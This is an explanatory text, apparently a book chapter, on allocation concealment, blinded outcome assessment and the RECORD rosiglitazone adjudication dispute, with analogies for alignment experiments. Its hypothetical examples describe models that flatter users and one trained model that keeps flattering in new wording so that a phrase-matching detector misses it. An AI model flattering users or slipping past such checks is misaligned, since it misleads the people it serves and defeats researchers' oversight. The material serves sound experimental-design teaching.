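| Control | 80 | 40 | 32 + 4 = 36 of 120 (30%) |

The drug seems to prevent a third of deaths. Neither a perfect placebo nor blinded assessors would correct this impression, because the deaths are real and everyone has counted them correctly. Enrolling ten times as many patients would only make the apparent benefit more convincing.

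Listing how many severe cases were in each group would not always reveal the problem, because a doctor can judge severity from things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks when he walks in. The groups may then match on paper even though one is sicker.

Thomas Chalmers and colleagues (1983), in *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, looked for signs of this in 145 papers on heart attack treatments. They sorted the papers by how the researchers had assigned patients, then counted how many had a statistically significant imbalance in at least one characteristic that affects prognosis, and how many had a significant difference in death rates.

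| Assignment | Papers | Imbalance at the start | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and concealed | 57 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Random, perhaps not concealed | 45 | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Not random | 43 | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Some imbalance is expected by chance. A trial that compares three unrelated characteristics, testing each at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The rate of imbalance in the papers with concealed assignment is therefore roughly what chance would produce, depending on how many characteristics they compared. The imbalances in the other papers are harder to explain by chance.

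This does not prove that poor concealment caused the differences in deaths. The papers tested different treatments, some of which may have worked better than others, and researchers who didn't conceal assignments may have been careless in other ways. The comparison between the two randomised categories is also based on small numbers, since only 5 papers in one category and 11 in the other reported a difference in deaths. But how well the treatments worked can hardly explain the imbalances that existed before treatment began. Later studies that pool many more trials give better estimates of how much poor concealment matters.

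### Assigning models, seeds and prompts

An alignment researcher may assign models, training runs or prompts to groups. Suppose she has twenty models that all flatter their users, and wants to use her method on ten and keep the rest as a baseline. If she has spent a week talking to them, she knows which ones flatter most. She may put the more promising ones in the method group because they seem like "cleaner" examples, much as the recruiting doctor turned away severe cases.

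She should instead write a final list of eligible models and then have a script divide it at random. She could also pair models that flatter about equally and have the script choose one from each pair, much as the Mayo Clinic researchers paired patients and tossed a coin. If she drops a model after seeing its assignment, she should have to report it.

AI researchers, unlike doctors, can copy their subjects. If both groups start from copies of the same model, nobody can put the easier subject in the method group. But the researcher can still choose among training runs, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that behave differently. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples.

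Suppose her method has no effect and models flatter in 40% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. If she trains five models with the method and reports the best, it will flatter in about 34% of answers on average. Choosing the best seed will therefore make the method look about six points better than a single baseline run, which will average 40%.

Publishing the seeds doesn't solve this, because she may have tried fifty and published five. She would do better to freeze her code first and then have a colleague's script draw the seeds for both groups. The MRC's central office followed the same order, accepting the patient before opening the envelope. She should then report every run, including failures. If some runs crash, she should replace them according to a rule written beforehand that applies equally to both groups. Otherwise she can dismiss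 a disappointing run of her method as a technical fault and restart it.

Both models can usually answer the same prompts, but some tasks can go to only one model. For example, a human tester who has a long conversation with one model would remember it when repeating the task with the other. In such cases, a script should assign the tasks after the researcher has fixed the list. The script should also pick the prompts to hold out for the final test before the researcher has seen how any model answers them.

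A script can only assign the tasks that people submit, though. In trials of AI coding tools, some developers have withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Random assignment can still make the two groups comparable, but the result will apply only to the tasks developers were willing to submit.

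## How much unblinded assessment exaggerates results

In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was getting.

The trial enrolled 168 people with steadily worsening multiple sclerosis. All had got worse by at least one point in the previous year on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, the usual measure of disability from the disease, which runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis). One group of 55 received cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, through a drip, and also took a steroid. A second group of 57 took both drugs by mouth and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine removes the liquid part of the blood and replaces it. The other 56 had placebo drugs and a sham plasma exchange.

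Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (2001) compared the two sets of scores in *The impact of blinding on the results*. The unblinded neurologists' scores showed a benefit in the plasma exchange group at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the blinded neurologists' scores showed that neither treatment was better than placebo. Without the blinded scores, the trial would have supported giving patients a toxic drug and months of weekly plasma exchange, even though the treatment didn't help them.

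The unblinded neurologists saw no benefit from the drip, so knowing that a patient was on a real treatment was not enough to sway them. They may have expected more from the more elaborate treatment, but the scores don't record what they expected. Patients who had guessed their treatment correctly did no better or worse than those who hadn't, so the false benefit probably came from the neurologists and not from the patients' hopes.

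### The same patients, judged twice

One trial might be a fluke. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who works in Denmark, and his colleagues looked for other trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had both judged the same outcome. They found 51 and reported them in three reviews. The first (2012) covered outcomes with only two possibilities, such as healed or not healed, the second (2013) covered measurement scales, and the third (2014) covered the time until something happens. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, give the results:

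| Outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two possibilities | ROR 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Measurement scale | 0.23 standard deviations more benefit | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event, most trials | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Time until an event, trials in one eye infection | Ratio of hazard ratios 1.33 | 0.98 to 1.82 |

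A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores are spread. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. As with the ROR, a ratio of hazard ratios below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit than the blinded ones.

An ROR of 0.64 means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. In the invented eczema trial, where blinded assessors found that the drug spared 10 in every 100 patients, unblinded assessors with this much bias would find that it spared 16.

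*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, a review of trials in general medical journals, puts the exaggeration at between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. This range makes the biases look more different than they are, because the 27% refers to hazard ratios and the 68% to measurement scales. On those scales, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations is a 68% exaggeration only because the treatments improved scores by just a third of a standard deviation or so. Page and colleagues use a standard formula to convert such shifts into odds ratios. Under that formula, 0.23 standard deviations becomes an ROR of about 0.66, almost the same as for outcomes with two possible values.

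The trials in the last row compared a new oral version of a drug with the same drug given through a drip, for an eye infection, cytomegalovirus retinitis. Unblinded assessors seem to have judged the oral version more harshly than blinded assessors did, though chance could explain the difference. Perhaps the unblinded assessors trusted the drip more. If so, assessors lean towards the treatment they believe in, which is usually, but not always, the new one.

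These comparisons are convincing because the two assessors judge the same patients. Separate trials can differ in how ill their patients were, how the researchers concealed allocation, how many people dropped out and how carefully everyone worked, but within one trial these are the same for both assessors. An assessor who grades harshly doesn't distort the result, because she grades both groups harshly. The result can change only if something makes her treat the groups differently, and the most obvious candidate is knowing which treatment each patient received.

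The comparisons assume that the blinded assessor is right. In the multiple sclerosis trial, the unblinded neurologists also monitored the patients, so they may have known them better and noticed real improvements that the blinded neurologists missed. This seems unlikely to explain why they found a benefit in one treatment group and none in the other, but nobody can rule it out from the scores alone.

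A more serious problem is that few trials use two sets of assessors. Researchers may add a second set because they already suspect the first of bias, in which case the 51 trials would show more bias than most. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that comparisons within trials have no major risk of confounding, but say it isn't clear how far the results apply to other trials.

The number of people judging the outcome may also matter. Wang, Song and colleagues (2022) reviewed 80 meta-epidemiological studies in *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*. They report that unblinded assessment exaggerated benefits when a single observer judged the outcome, but not when several observers had to agree. They suggest using consensus when blinding is impossible. Consensus should help with one person's wishful thinking, but it's hard to see how it would help if all the observers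 hoped for the same result.

### Patients who know what they are getting

Patients who report their own pain are also assessors, and Hróbjartsson reviewed 12 trials that allow a similar comparison for them. In some trials, two groups received the treatment or a placebo without knowing which, and two other groups knew whether they were getting the treatment. Other trials had three groups, which received the treatment, no treatment, or a placebo that the researchers presented to patients as another real treatment.

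Patients who knew their treatment reported 0.56 standard deviations more benefit than patients who did not. By the same conversion, this is an ROR of about 0.36, a much larger bias than for unblinded assessors. But the patients could also have behaved differently, so this figure mixes performance bias with detection bias. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that control patients who know they are controls drop out more often than treated patients.

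Most of the evidence also comes from complementary medicine. Page and colleagues report an exaggeration of 0.63 standard deviations in acupuncture trials and 0.17 in others. They report almost none in drug trials. Patients who have had needles put in by an attentive practitioner have good reason to expect an effect, unlike patients who were told to go home and wait.

### Comparing one trial with another

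Because few trials have two sets of assessors, most meta-epidemiological studies compare separate trials. These trials usually come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of trials on the same question.

An influential 1995 study by Schulz and colleagues found that trials reported larger benefits if they lacked adequate allocation concealment or double-blinding. Wood and colleagues (2008) combined three such studies and found that inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 17% overall, by 31% for subjective outcomes and by 9% for objective ones. The BRANDO study (2012) combined the same three studies with four more and found that a lack of double-blinding exaggerated odds ratios by 23% for subjective outcomes, with little sign of bias for deaths.

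By 2016, researchers had good reason to think that poor safeguards do the most harm when the outcome depends on judgement. This would affect many trials. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, a study of 43 systematic reviews of drug treatments found that the main outcome was objective in only 38% of the pooled analyses.

The figures for allocation concealment don't quite fit this explanation, though. Page and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that poor concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 20% for subjective outcomes and hardly at all for deaths. But a recruiter who steers the sickest patients into the control group makes that group look worse on deaths as well as on pain, so the bias should affect both outcomes.

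One likely reason is that poorly concealed trials are often poorly blinded too. Moustgaard and her co-authors found that the odds of adequate concealment were three times as high in trials with blinded assessors as in trials without them. Some of the bias that researchers blamed on poor concealment may therefore have come from assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received. The BRANDO researchers adjusted their figures for double-blinding and the pattern remained. But "double-blind" can mean many things, so the adjustment may have missed some of the effect of poor blinding.

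The same confusion can make blinding look more important than it is. Suppose blinding assessors makes no difference and poor concealment exaggerates odds ratios by 20%. If two thirds of the blinded trials have good concealment but 40% of the unblinded ones do, the unblinded trials will show odds ratios about 6% more favourable on average. A researcher who compared the two sets of trials would attribute this difference to the lack of blinding.

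### Do deaths look biased too?

Comparing deaths is one way to check for this kind of confusion. An assessor can't misjudge whether a patient is alive, so any difference in deaths between blinded and unblinded trials must have a cause other than the assessor's judgment.

For the ROBES study, Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) compared 2,443 trials from 228 meta-analyses, using Cochrane reviewers' existing judgements of each trial's blinding. They give the results in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*. Trials with poor or unclear blinding exaggerated odds ratios by 13% on average, but the exaggeration was the same for deaths as for subjective outcomes.

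| Type of outcome | ROR in BRANDO | ROR in ROBES |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.97) |
| Other objective outcomes | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) | 0.94 (0.81 to 1.10) |
| Subjective outcomes | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93) |

Unblinded doctors could have prevented some deaths by taking better care of the treated patients. Or the unblinded trials may have had other faults. When Savović and her co-authors adjusted for the other faults that reviewers had recorded, the ROR for deaths moved to 0.87, and the data were then consistent with blinding making no difference. Whatever the cause, it could also have affected subjective outcomes, in which case biased assessment would account for less of the exaggeration.

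The ROBES data are rough because they come from hundreds of reviewers with different standards and amounts of training. The reviewers also rated blinding as unclear in about a quarter of the trials. Inconsistent and unclear ratings tend to hide real differences, including any difference between deaths and subjective outcomes.

Wang and colleagues found more support for that difference. For binary outcomes, a lack of double-blinding exaggerated results to a statistically significant degree in four of five studies of subjective outcomes and two of eight studies of objective ones. But counting studies doesn't account for some of them analysing the same trials, or for large studies being able to detect effects that small ones would miss. Only 23 of their 80 studies had published a protocol, so researchers could often have chosen which comparisons to report after seeing the results.

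### The study that found nothing

Moustgaard and her co-authors designed a study called MetaBLIND to avoid many of these problems. They screened all 1,042 Cochrane reviews published or updated over about a year and included 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Two people read each trial report to work out who had been blinded, instead of relying on the word "double-blind". Moustgaard's team emailed the researchers behind 54 trials whose reports were unclear and got 28 replies.

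The team then made five separate comparisons:

| Who was unblinded | Who determined the outcome | Meta-analyses | ROR (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients | 18 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 14 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | The providers, by decisions such as readmission | 29 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare providers | Blinded observers or patients | 13 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
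| Observers | The observers, for subjective outcomes | 46 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

A credible interval is a range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. All five intervals include 1, so MetaBLIND found no evidence that a lack of blinding exaggerates benefits on average. Adjusting for allocation concealment, missing data or trial size barely changed this result.

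The team also tested whether bias grows as outcomes become more subjective. Two researchers scored each outcome's subjectivity from 1 to 3 without seeing any results. Heart rate scored 1, an infected surgical wound 2 and a depression scale 3. The ROR rose with the score, from 0.94 to 1.05 to 1.10, whereas it should fall if more subjective outcomes are more prone to bias. The intervals are too wide to show that the rise is real, but the results don't support the expected fall.

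These results surprised the MetaBLIND team, who were not sceptics trying to discredit blinding. Hróbjartsson, whose own reviews had found large biases, helped to conceive the study, and four members of the ROBES team also worked on it.

They offer two main explanations. Blinding may matter less, on average, than most researchers believe, or the method may be unable to detect the bias because the trials differ in other ways and are too few to give a precise estimate.

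For the second reading to be right, something must have hidden the bias. The usual confounding would make the bias look larger, because careless trials tend to be unblinded and to exaggerate benefits. Pragmatic trials could have hidden it. They enroll a wide range of patients and often skip blinding, and their treatments tend to look less effective because they don't ensure that every patient follows the treatment. If many of the unblinded trials in MetaBLIND were pragmatic, a smaller true benefit could have cancelled out the assessors' exaggeration.

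The choice of trials could also have hidden some bias. MetaBLIND could only use meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials. In fields where researchers know that assessors are easily swayed, every trial may use blinding, leaving nothing to compare. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results look alike. Some "blinded" trials will also have lost their blinding, for example because of side effects, which makes the two kinds of trial more similar than they appear.

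These objections are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they account for the result. If MetaBLIND had found an ROR of 0.8, few people would have searched long for reasons why the true value might be closer to 1.

### An average that fits all the evidence

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined evidence from 47 studies, including MetaBLIND. Comparisons between trials gave an ROR of 0.82 for unblinded assessors (interval 0.71 to 0.96), and comparisons within 83 trials gave 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). Pitre and colleagues had moderate confidence in the within-trial comparisons and low confidence in the between-trial ones.

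They are right that pooling so many studies gives a more precise answer than MetaBLIND could, but precision doesn't help if the studies share a bias. They rated nearly all the studies as having a high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because the studies seldom adjusted for poor allocation concealment or published a protocol. Their only adjusted figure for assessors, 1.04, comes from 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND.

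Comparisons within trials are better evidence, and they now show a pooled exaggeration of 14%, down from 36% in Hróbjartsson's first review. One of the three studies behind the new figure compared how local doctors and blinded central reviewers in cancer trials judged whether tumours had responded to treatment.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An ROR of 0.9 lies within the intervals from Hróbjartsson's 2012 review and MetaBLIND, and within both pooled intervals. The four intervals are not independent, because the pooled figures include the other two studies, and such different trials may have no single true ROR. But if a single average is needed for unblinded assessors, about 0.9 would be a sensible guess. At that ROR, the drug in the eczema trial would appear to spare between 11 and 12 patients in every hundred when it really spared 10.

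That is a small bias, but Pitre and colleagues point out that many medical treatments have small effects. A drug that does nothing could appear to spare two patients in every hundred, and in a large enough trial, the result would be statistically significant.

The results for patients are further apart. Hróbjartsson's ROR of 0.36 falls well outside MetaBLIND's interval of 0.61 to 1.34, but it came from trials of complementary medicine, which accounted for only one of the 18 meta-analyses in the corresponding part of MetaBLIND. Both results could be right if knowing which treatment they are getting affects people having acupuncture much more than people taking tablets.

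MetaBLIND's estimate for patients is also unstable. When MetaBLIND excluded a few trials whose blinding was unclear, the ROR went from 0.91 to 1.10. This reverses the direction of the effect, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

### What the average hides

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct a single unblinded trial's result by the average exaggeration. The bias differs from trial to trial, and in the ROBES study it varied much more when the outcome was subjective than when it was death.

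The ROBES estimates imply, by a rough calculation, that the ROR for a single unblinded trial with a subjective outcome could range from about 0.5 to 1.5. A trial with an ROR of 0.5 would roughly double the apparent effect on the odds, while one with an ROR of 1.5 would hide a real benefit. The true range is probably wider, because this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the estimates.

According to Pitre and his co-authors, the likelihood of bias should depend partly on what investigators and patients expect, how much interpretation the outcome needs, and whether doctors have other effective treatments they could give to one group more than the other. If the outcome is objective and doctors have no other effective treatment to give, an unblinded trial is probably safe from bias. The streptomycin trial, which counted deaths, came close to meeting these conditions.

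The list is plausible, but researchers haven't tested most of it. Even for the most obvious item, the subjectivity of the outcome, the evidence is mixed. Wood, BRANDO and the 2016 and 2022 reviews support it, while ROBES found no clear difference in average bias and MetaBLIND found no effect of subjectivity. The mechanism is hard to doubt in some cases, since the neurologists' scores of the same patients differed. But nobody can yet predict how much an unblinded assessor will distort a given outcome.

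Pitre and colleagues conclude that readers should be cautious about all unblinded trials because they can't tell which ones to trust. Moustgaard and her co-authors recommend blinding wherever it is feasible, despite their own result. Blinding costs money and complicates trials, so this advice is easier to accept when it means blinding assessors, which is often cheap, than when it means giving patients months of dummy injections.

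Pitre and colleagues also want more trials to include small experiments on their own methods. A trial could, for instance, have both blinded and unblinded assessors examine a random sample of its patients. This would measure the bias for that trial's assessors and outcome, which an average across trials cannot do.

### Grading the same answers twice

An alignment researcher can run this experiment for very little money, because a model's answers stay the same however many people grade them. In a clinical trial, a patient has to sit through a second examination, and her condition may have changed since the first.

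Suppose the researcher with the method against flattery has 200 answers from her new model and 200 from the baseline. She recruits graders and has a script divide them into two groups at random. Both groups grade all the answers, but only one group sees which model wrote each answer. The invented results are:

| Graders | New model: flattering answers | Baseline: flattering answers | Odds ratio |
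|---|---|---|---|
| Labels hidden | 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.64 |
| Labels shown | 50 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.50 |

The ROR is 0.50/0.64, or 0.78. Her method reduced flattery by 10 percentage points according to the graders who couldn't see the labels, and by 15 according to those who could. She should report the first figure as her result and use the second to judge how far to distrust her earlier experiments in which the graders saw the labels.

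Paid graders from outside the team may not care which model wins, so they might grade the same way with or without the labels. That wouldn't show that the researcher and her colleagues can grade their own model's answers fairly when they can see the labels, because they hope for a particular result. To measure their bias, she would have to include herself and her colleagues among the graders, and they would need to grade answers they had never seen before.

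## Judging outcomes blind in an open-label trial: RECORD

When researchers can't hide a treatment from patients and doctors, they can still hide it from whoever judges the outcome, as the streptomycin trial did with its X-rays. Large modern trials often give this job, called adjudication, to a committee. The researchers assign patients at random and treat them openly. Whenever a patient may have had a heart attack or a stroke, they send the committee a file with every mention of the treatment removed. The weakness of this method is that someone who knows the treatment usually decides whether to send a file.

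This became a public dispute in the case of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010) describes how European regulators first rejected the drug and then approved it in 2000. It lowered blood sugar, a surrogate outcome, but nobody knew what it did to the heart. The regulators therefore required the company to run a long trial, which became RECORD.

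RECORD ran from 2001 to 2008 and included 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes. Of these, 2,220 took rosiglitazone with one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea, and the other 2,227 took both older drugs. Patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking. The trial could have been blinded, since rosiglitazone is a tablet and a later trial of it, TIDE, was double-blind. Bo Odlind, who had handled the company's first application on behalf of the European regulator, criticised the open design.

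### From chest pain to a recorded heart attack

Suppose a man in the rosiglitazone group wakes with chest pain. He must decide whether to see a doctor, and the doctor must then decide whether to send him to hospital. RECORD could count a heart attack only if he was admitted. Its definition also required a blood test showing damage to the heart muscle, and either typical symptoms or new changes on an electrocardiogram.

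Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) describe the next steps in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. The trial's doctor at the local site reported the admission on a paper form. Monitors visited the sites and checked reports of serious side effects for anything the doctors had missed. Quintiles, a research contractor, collected the documents and prepared a blinded file. Two physicians on the committee read it independently, and if they disagreed, the whole committee decided.

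The committee didn't know which treatment the man was receiving, but he and his doctor did. A doctor who trusts rosiglitazone may attribute the pain to indigestion and send him home, while one who has read alarming news about the drug may admit him as a precaution.

Small differences in referral can greatly distort a trial's result. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart, and 40 of every 1,000 patients in each group have a heart attack. Doctors refer 36 of the 40 cases in the control group but only 30 in the drug group. Even if the committee judges every case correctly, the drug will seem to prevent one heart attack in six, because the committee can reject referred cases but can't add heart attacks that nobody reported.

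### The complaint about RECORD

RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the older drugs. The main outcome was death or hospital admission from cardiovascular disease. The company could claim success if the confidence interval for the hazard ratio stayed below 1.20. In the 2009 results, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 controls had such an event. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.16, so the trial succeeded.

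A 2007 meta-analysis of 42 trials found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. RECORD had too few heart attacks to confirm this increase or rule it out. Its hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63.

Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviewed 549 of the patients' case files, 100 picked at random and the rest because of disputes over adjudication. The FDA requires companies to hand over these files, but few people read them, and one patient's file in RECORD ran to 1,438 pages. Marciniak found 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one. In eight cases, all involving patients on rosiglitazone, nobody had referred a possible event to the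 committee.

If doctors were equally likely to miss a referral in either group, the chance of all eight being on rosiglitazone would be about 1 in 250. That figure overstates the evidence, because Marciniak sorted the problems into many categories and one of them could easily look lopsided by chance. The four-to-one ratio is harder to explain by chance. But deciding what counts as a serious problem takes judgement, and if Marciniak could see which drug each patient took, his count needs the same caution as any unblinded assessor's. Ellis Unger, another FDA official, called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and said that an FDA inspection had found no pervasive problems.

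Marciniak also calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, fewer than one per hundred patients, would have raised the relative risk to 1.4 and made it statistically significant.

At a public meeting in July 2010, FDA adviser Nancy Geller said that re-adjudicating everything was one of the only ways to learn anything from RECORD. That September, the FDA restricted rosiglitazone and the European regulator suspended it (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012, *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*). The FDA also told GlaxoSmithKline to commission an independent review, which, according to the medical news site MDedge, was meant to catch events that had never properly reached the committee.

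### Searching the records again

A second committee reading the same files could not have found those events, so the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which did the review, searched the trial's whole database. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) explains how the search was done.

GlaxoSmithKline first removed the patients' identities, their assigned treatment and any other diabetes drugs from the records. Duke's staff checked for anything the company had missed. A computer program then scanned the forms for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, including forms that reported a minor side effect and no hospital admission. Staff also read the paper records and found another 49 suspected heart attacks and 28 suspected strokes. Duke's rules barred anyone who might know a patient's treatment from filtering the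 suspected events before the physicians saw them.

After removing duplicates, Duke had 1,896 suspected heart attacks and strokes to judge. Two physicians independently judged most of them, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements. To check the work, other physicians re-judged 100 of these events, chosen at random, without seeing the first decisions, and reversed one.

Mahaffey and his co-authors give the results, using RECORD's original definitions:

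| Outcome | Original committee: rosiglitazone / control | Hazard ratio | Duke: rosiglitazone / control | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60 / 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 88 / 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
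| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

Duke found four more patients with heart attacks in each group, far short of 15 more on rosiglitazone alone. A newer FDA definition, which dropped the requirement for a hospital admission, added 14 heart attacks but moved the hazard ratio only to 1.15. If anyone tampered with the cases after the sites reported them, it made little difference to the result.

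Duke's review doesn't settle whether doctors reported heart attacks equally in the two groups, because it could only find events that had left some trace in the records. If a doctor mistook a heart attack for indigestion and wrote nothing down, both Duke and the first committee would have missed it. Duke sent the sites 70 requests for more information about suspected heart attacks and strokes, and received some in response to 19. Many research teams had disbanded. Mahaffey and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many events the sites never reported, and that they could not overcome other biases from the open design.

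### The FDA's decision

FDA reviewers disagreed about the results in June 2013. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports that Preston Dunnmon found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety outcomes, but Marciniak still disagreed. An NEJM blog quotes an FDA review that accepted Duke's analysis of deaths but warned that "no amount of analytical rigor" could make up for a weak design.

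In November 2013 the FDA lifted some of the restrictions. It said its concern was "considerably reduced" and that RECORD did not confirm the increase in heart attacks seen in 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). FDA (2015) announced the end of the drug's remaining special safety programme.

The figures for deaths support the FDA's decision best. Counting deaths doesn't depend on someone choosing to refer a patient's chest pain for review, and Duke knew whether 96% of the patients were alive at the end of the trial. The figures for heart attacks support the decision much less. RECORD didn't confirm a 43% increase, but it couldn't rule one out, because its confidence interval extends to a 59% increase. Mahaffey and colleagues write that only a large double-blind trial could settle the question. TIDE was meant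 to be that trial, but the FDA had stopped it in 2010.

### Is a committee worth its cost?

The two committees often disagreed about individual patients. Of 251 deaths that both classified, they gave different causes for 52. The hazard ratios barely changed, because the disagreements were spread fairly evenly between the treatment groups.

This seems to be common. A Cochrane review comparing central committees with local assessors (Ndounga Diakou et al., 2016) found no difference, on average, in the estimated treatment effect. Some trialists therefore argue that adjudication is often not worth its cost, since a trial has to collect hospital records, translate them, remove mentions of the treatment and pay several physicians to read them, only to get much the same answer. The argument is strong for double-blind trials, because the local doctors don't know the treatment and so can't be biased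 by it.

It is weaker for open trials whose outcomes require judgement, where unblinded assessors can be badly wrong, as in the multiple sclerosis trial. Agreement between a committee and the local doctors is also less reassuring if the committee sees only the cases those doctors refer, because both would then miss the same events.

Even errors that affect both groups equally can matter in a safety trial. Suppose 80 patients on a drug and 50 controls have real heart attacks, a ratio of 1.6. If careless doctors wrongly record another 40 heart attacks in each group, the counts become 120 and 90, and the ratio falls to 1.33. Making the difference between groups look smaller hurts a company trying to show that a new treatment works, but helps one trying to show that a drug is safe.

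A committee can save money by judging only some of the events. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* (Scirica, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes a blinded second review of another diabetes trial. The reviewers re-examined every possible admission for heart failure, every possible major cardiovascular event that the first committee had ruled out, and a random subset of events. Including the rejected events is sensible because checking only confirmed ones would miss any that were wrongly rejected. But in an open-label trial, money would probably be better spent on looking for events in the same way in both groups, for instance by giving everyone an electrocardiogram on fixed dates, than on another panel of judges.

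### Blinding model transcripts

An alignment researcher faces the same referral problem when she has more transcripts (records of what a model wrote) than anyone can grade. Suppose the researcher testing the method to reduce flattery has 5,000 conversations from her new model and 5,000 from the baseline. If she skims them and sends the graders the ones that look suspicious, she is choosing cases knowing which model wrote them, just as RECORD's local doctors referred cases knowing which drug each patient took. She may well judge the baseline's answers more harshly.

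Using a program to pick them avoids this, but a program that doesn't know which model wrote an answer can still favour one of them. Hers searches for gushing phrases such as "brilliant idea". Training has taught the new model to avoid those phrases, but it still agrees with users who are wrong. The invented results are:

| | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged by the program and confirmed by graders | 200 | 100 |
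| Random 5% of the unflagged conversations | 240 | 245 |
| Flattering conversations in that 5% | 0 | 5 |
| Estimated total of flattering conversations | 200 | 200 |

Judging by the flagged conversations alone, the method seems to halve flattery, but the random sample suggests that it only teaches the model to flatter in different words. Five conversations give a rough estimate, so she should grade a larger sample before giving up on the method. Duke took the same precaution by having a physician recheck 5% of the patients for whom staff had found nothing in the paper records.

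The simplest solution is to send the graders every transcript. If there are too many, a script should draw a random sample of each model's transcripts, using a rule she fixed before seeing any output. She can add flagged transcripts to find rare behaviour, but she has to count them separately or weight them according to how likely the script was to choose them.

Next, a script should remove anything that identifies the model, such as the name of the method, file names, dates and run numbers. If the two models had different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the script should remove those too. If graders need those instructions to judge an answer, for instance because the model was told not to discuss a topic, she can give them one neutral description of the task for both models. Someone who isn't grading should check a sample of the cleaned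 transcripts for leaks, because an answer may refer to the model's instructions. She shouldn't clean the transcripts by hand, since she would be deciding case by case what the graders see.

The script should then shuffle the transcripts from both models together and give each one a random number. Otherwise, graders may read all of one model's answers first and become stricter or tired by the time they reach the other's. A colleague should keep the key linking numbers to models until the grades are final. At least two people should grade each transcript independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

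After recording each grade, the graders should guess which model wrote the answer. If they guess much better than chance, something is revealing the model's identity, though it may only be that the method reduced flattery and the graders noticed. A later section explains how to distinguish this from a failure of blinding.

Even then, a trained-in style can reveal which model wrote an answer, as curtness might in the flattery test. Suppose another method trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples that all open with an apology and end by suggesting a safer topic. A grader who recognises this pattern and thinks well of the method may pass a borderline answer that opens with the apology but then gives half of the dangerous instructions. The script can't simply delete the apology, because the grader may have to judge the wording of the refusal too.

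The researcher could have another model rewrite all the answers in the same plain style. That might work if the graders are checking for usable instructions, as long as the rewriting doesn't add or remove any. It would ruin a test of flattery, where graders judge the tone. She could also give each grader too few transcripts to learn the style, or replace "Is this a good refusal?" with a narrower question, such as whether the answer names the chemical the user asked for. An LLM judge can start afresh with every transcript, so it can't learn the style from earlier ones, but it has its own biases.

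## Trial registries and locked analysis plans

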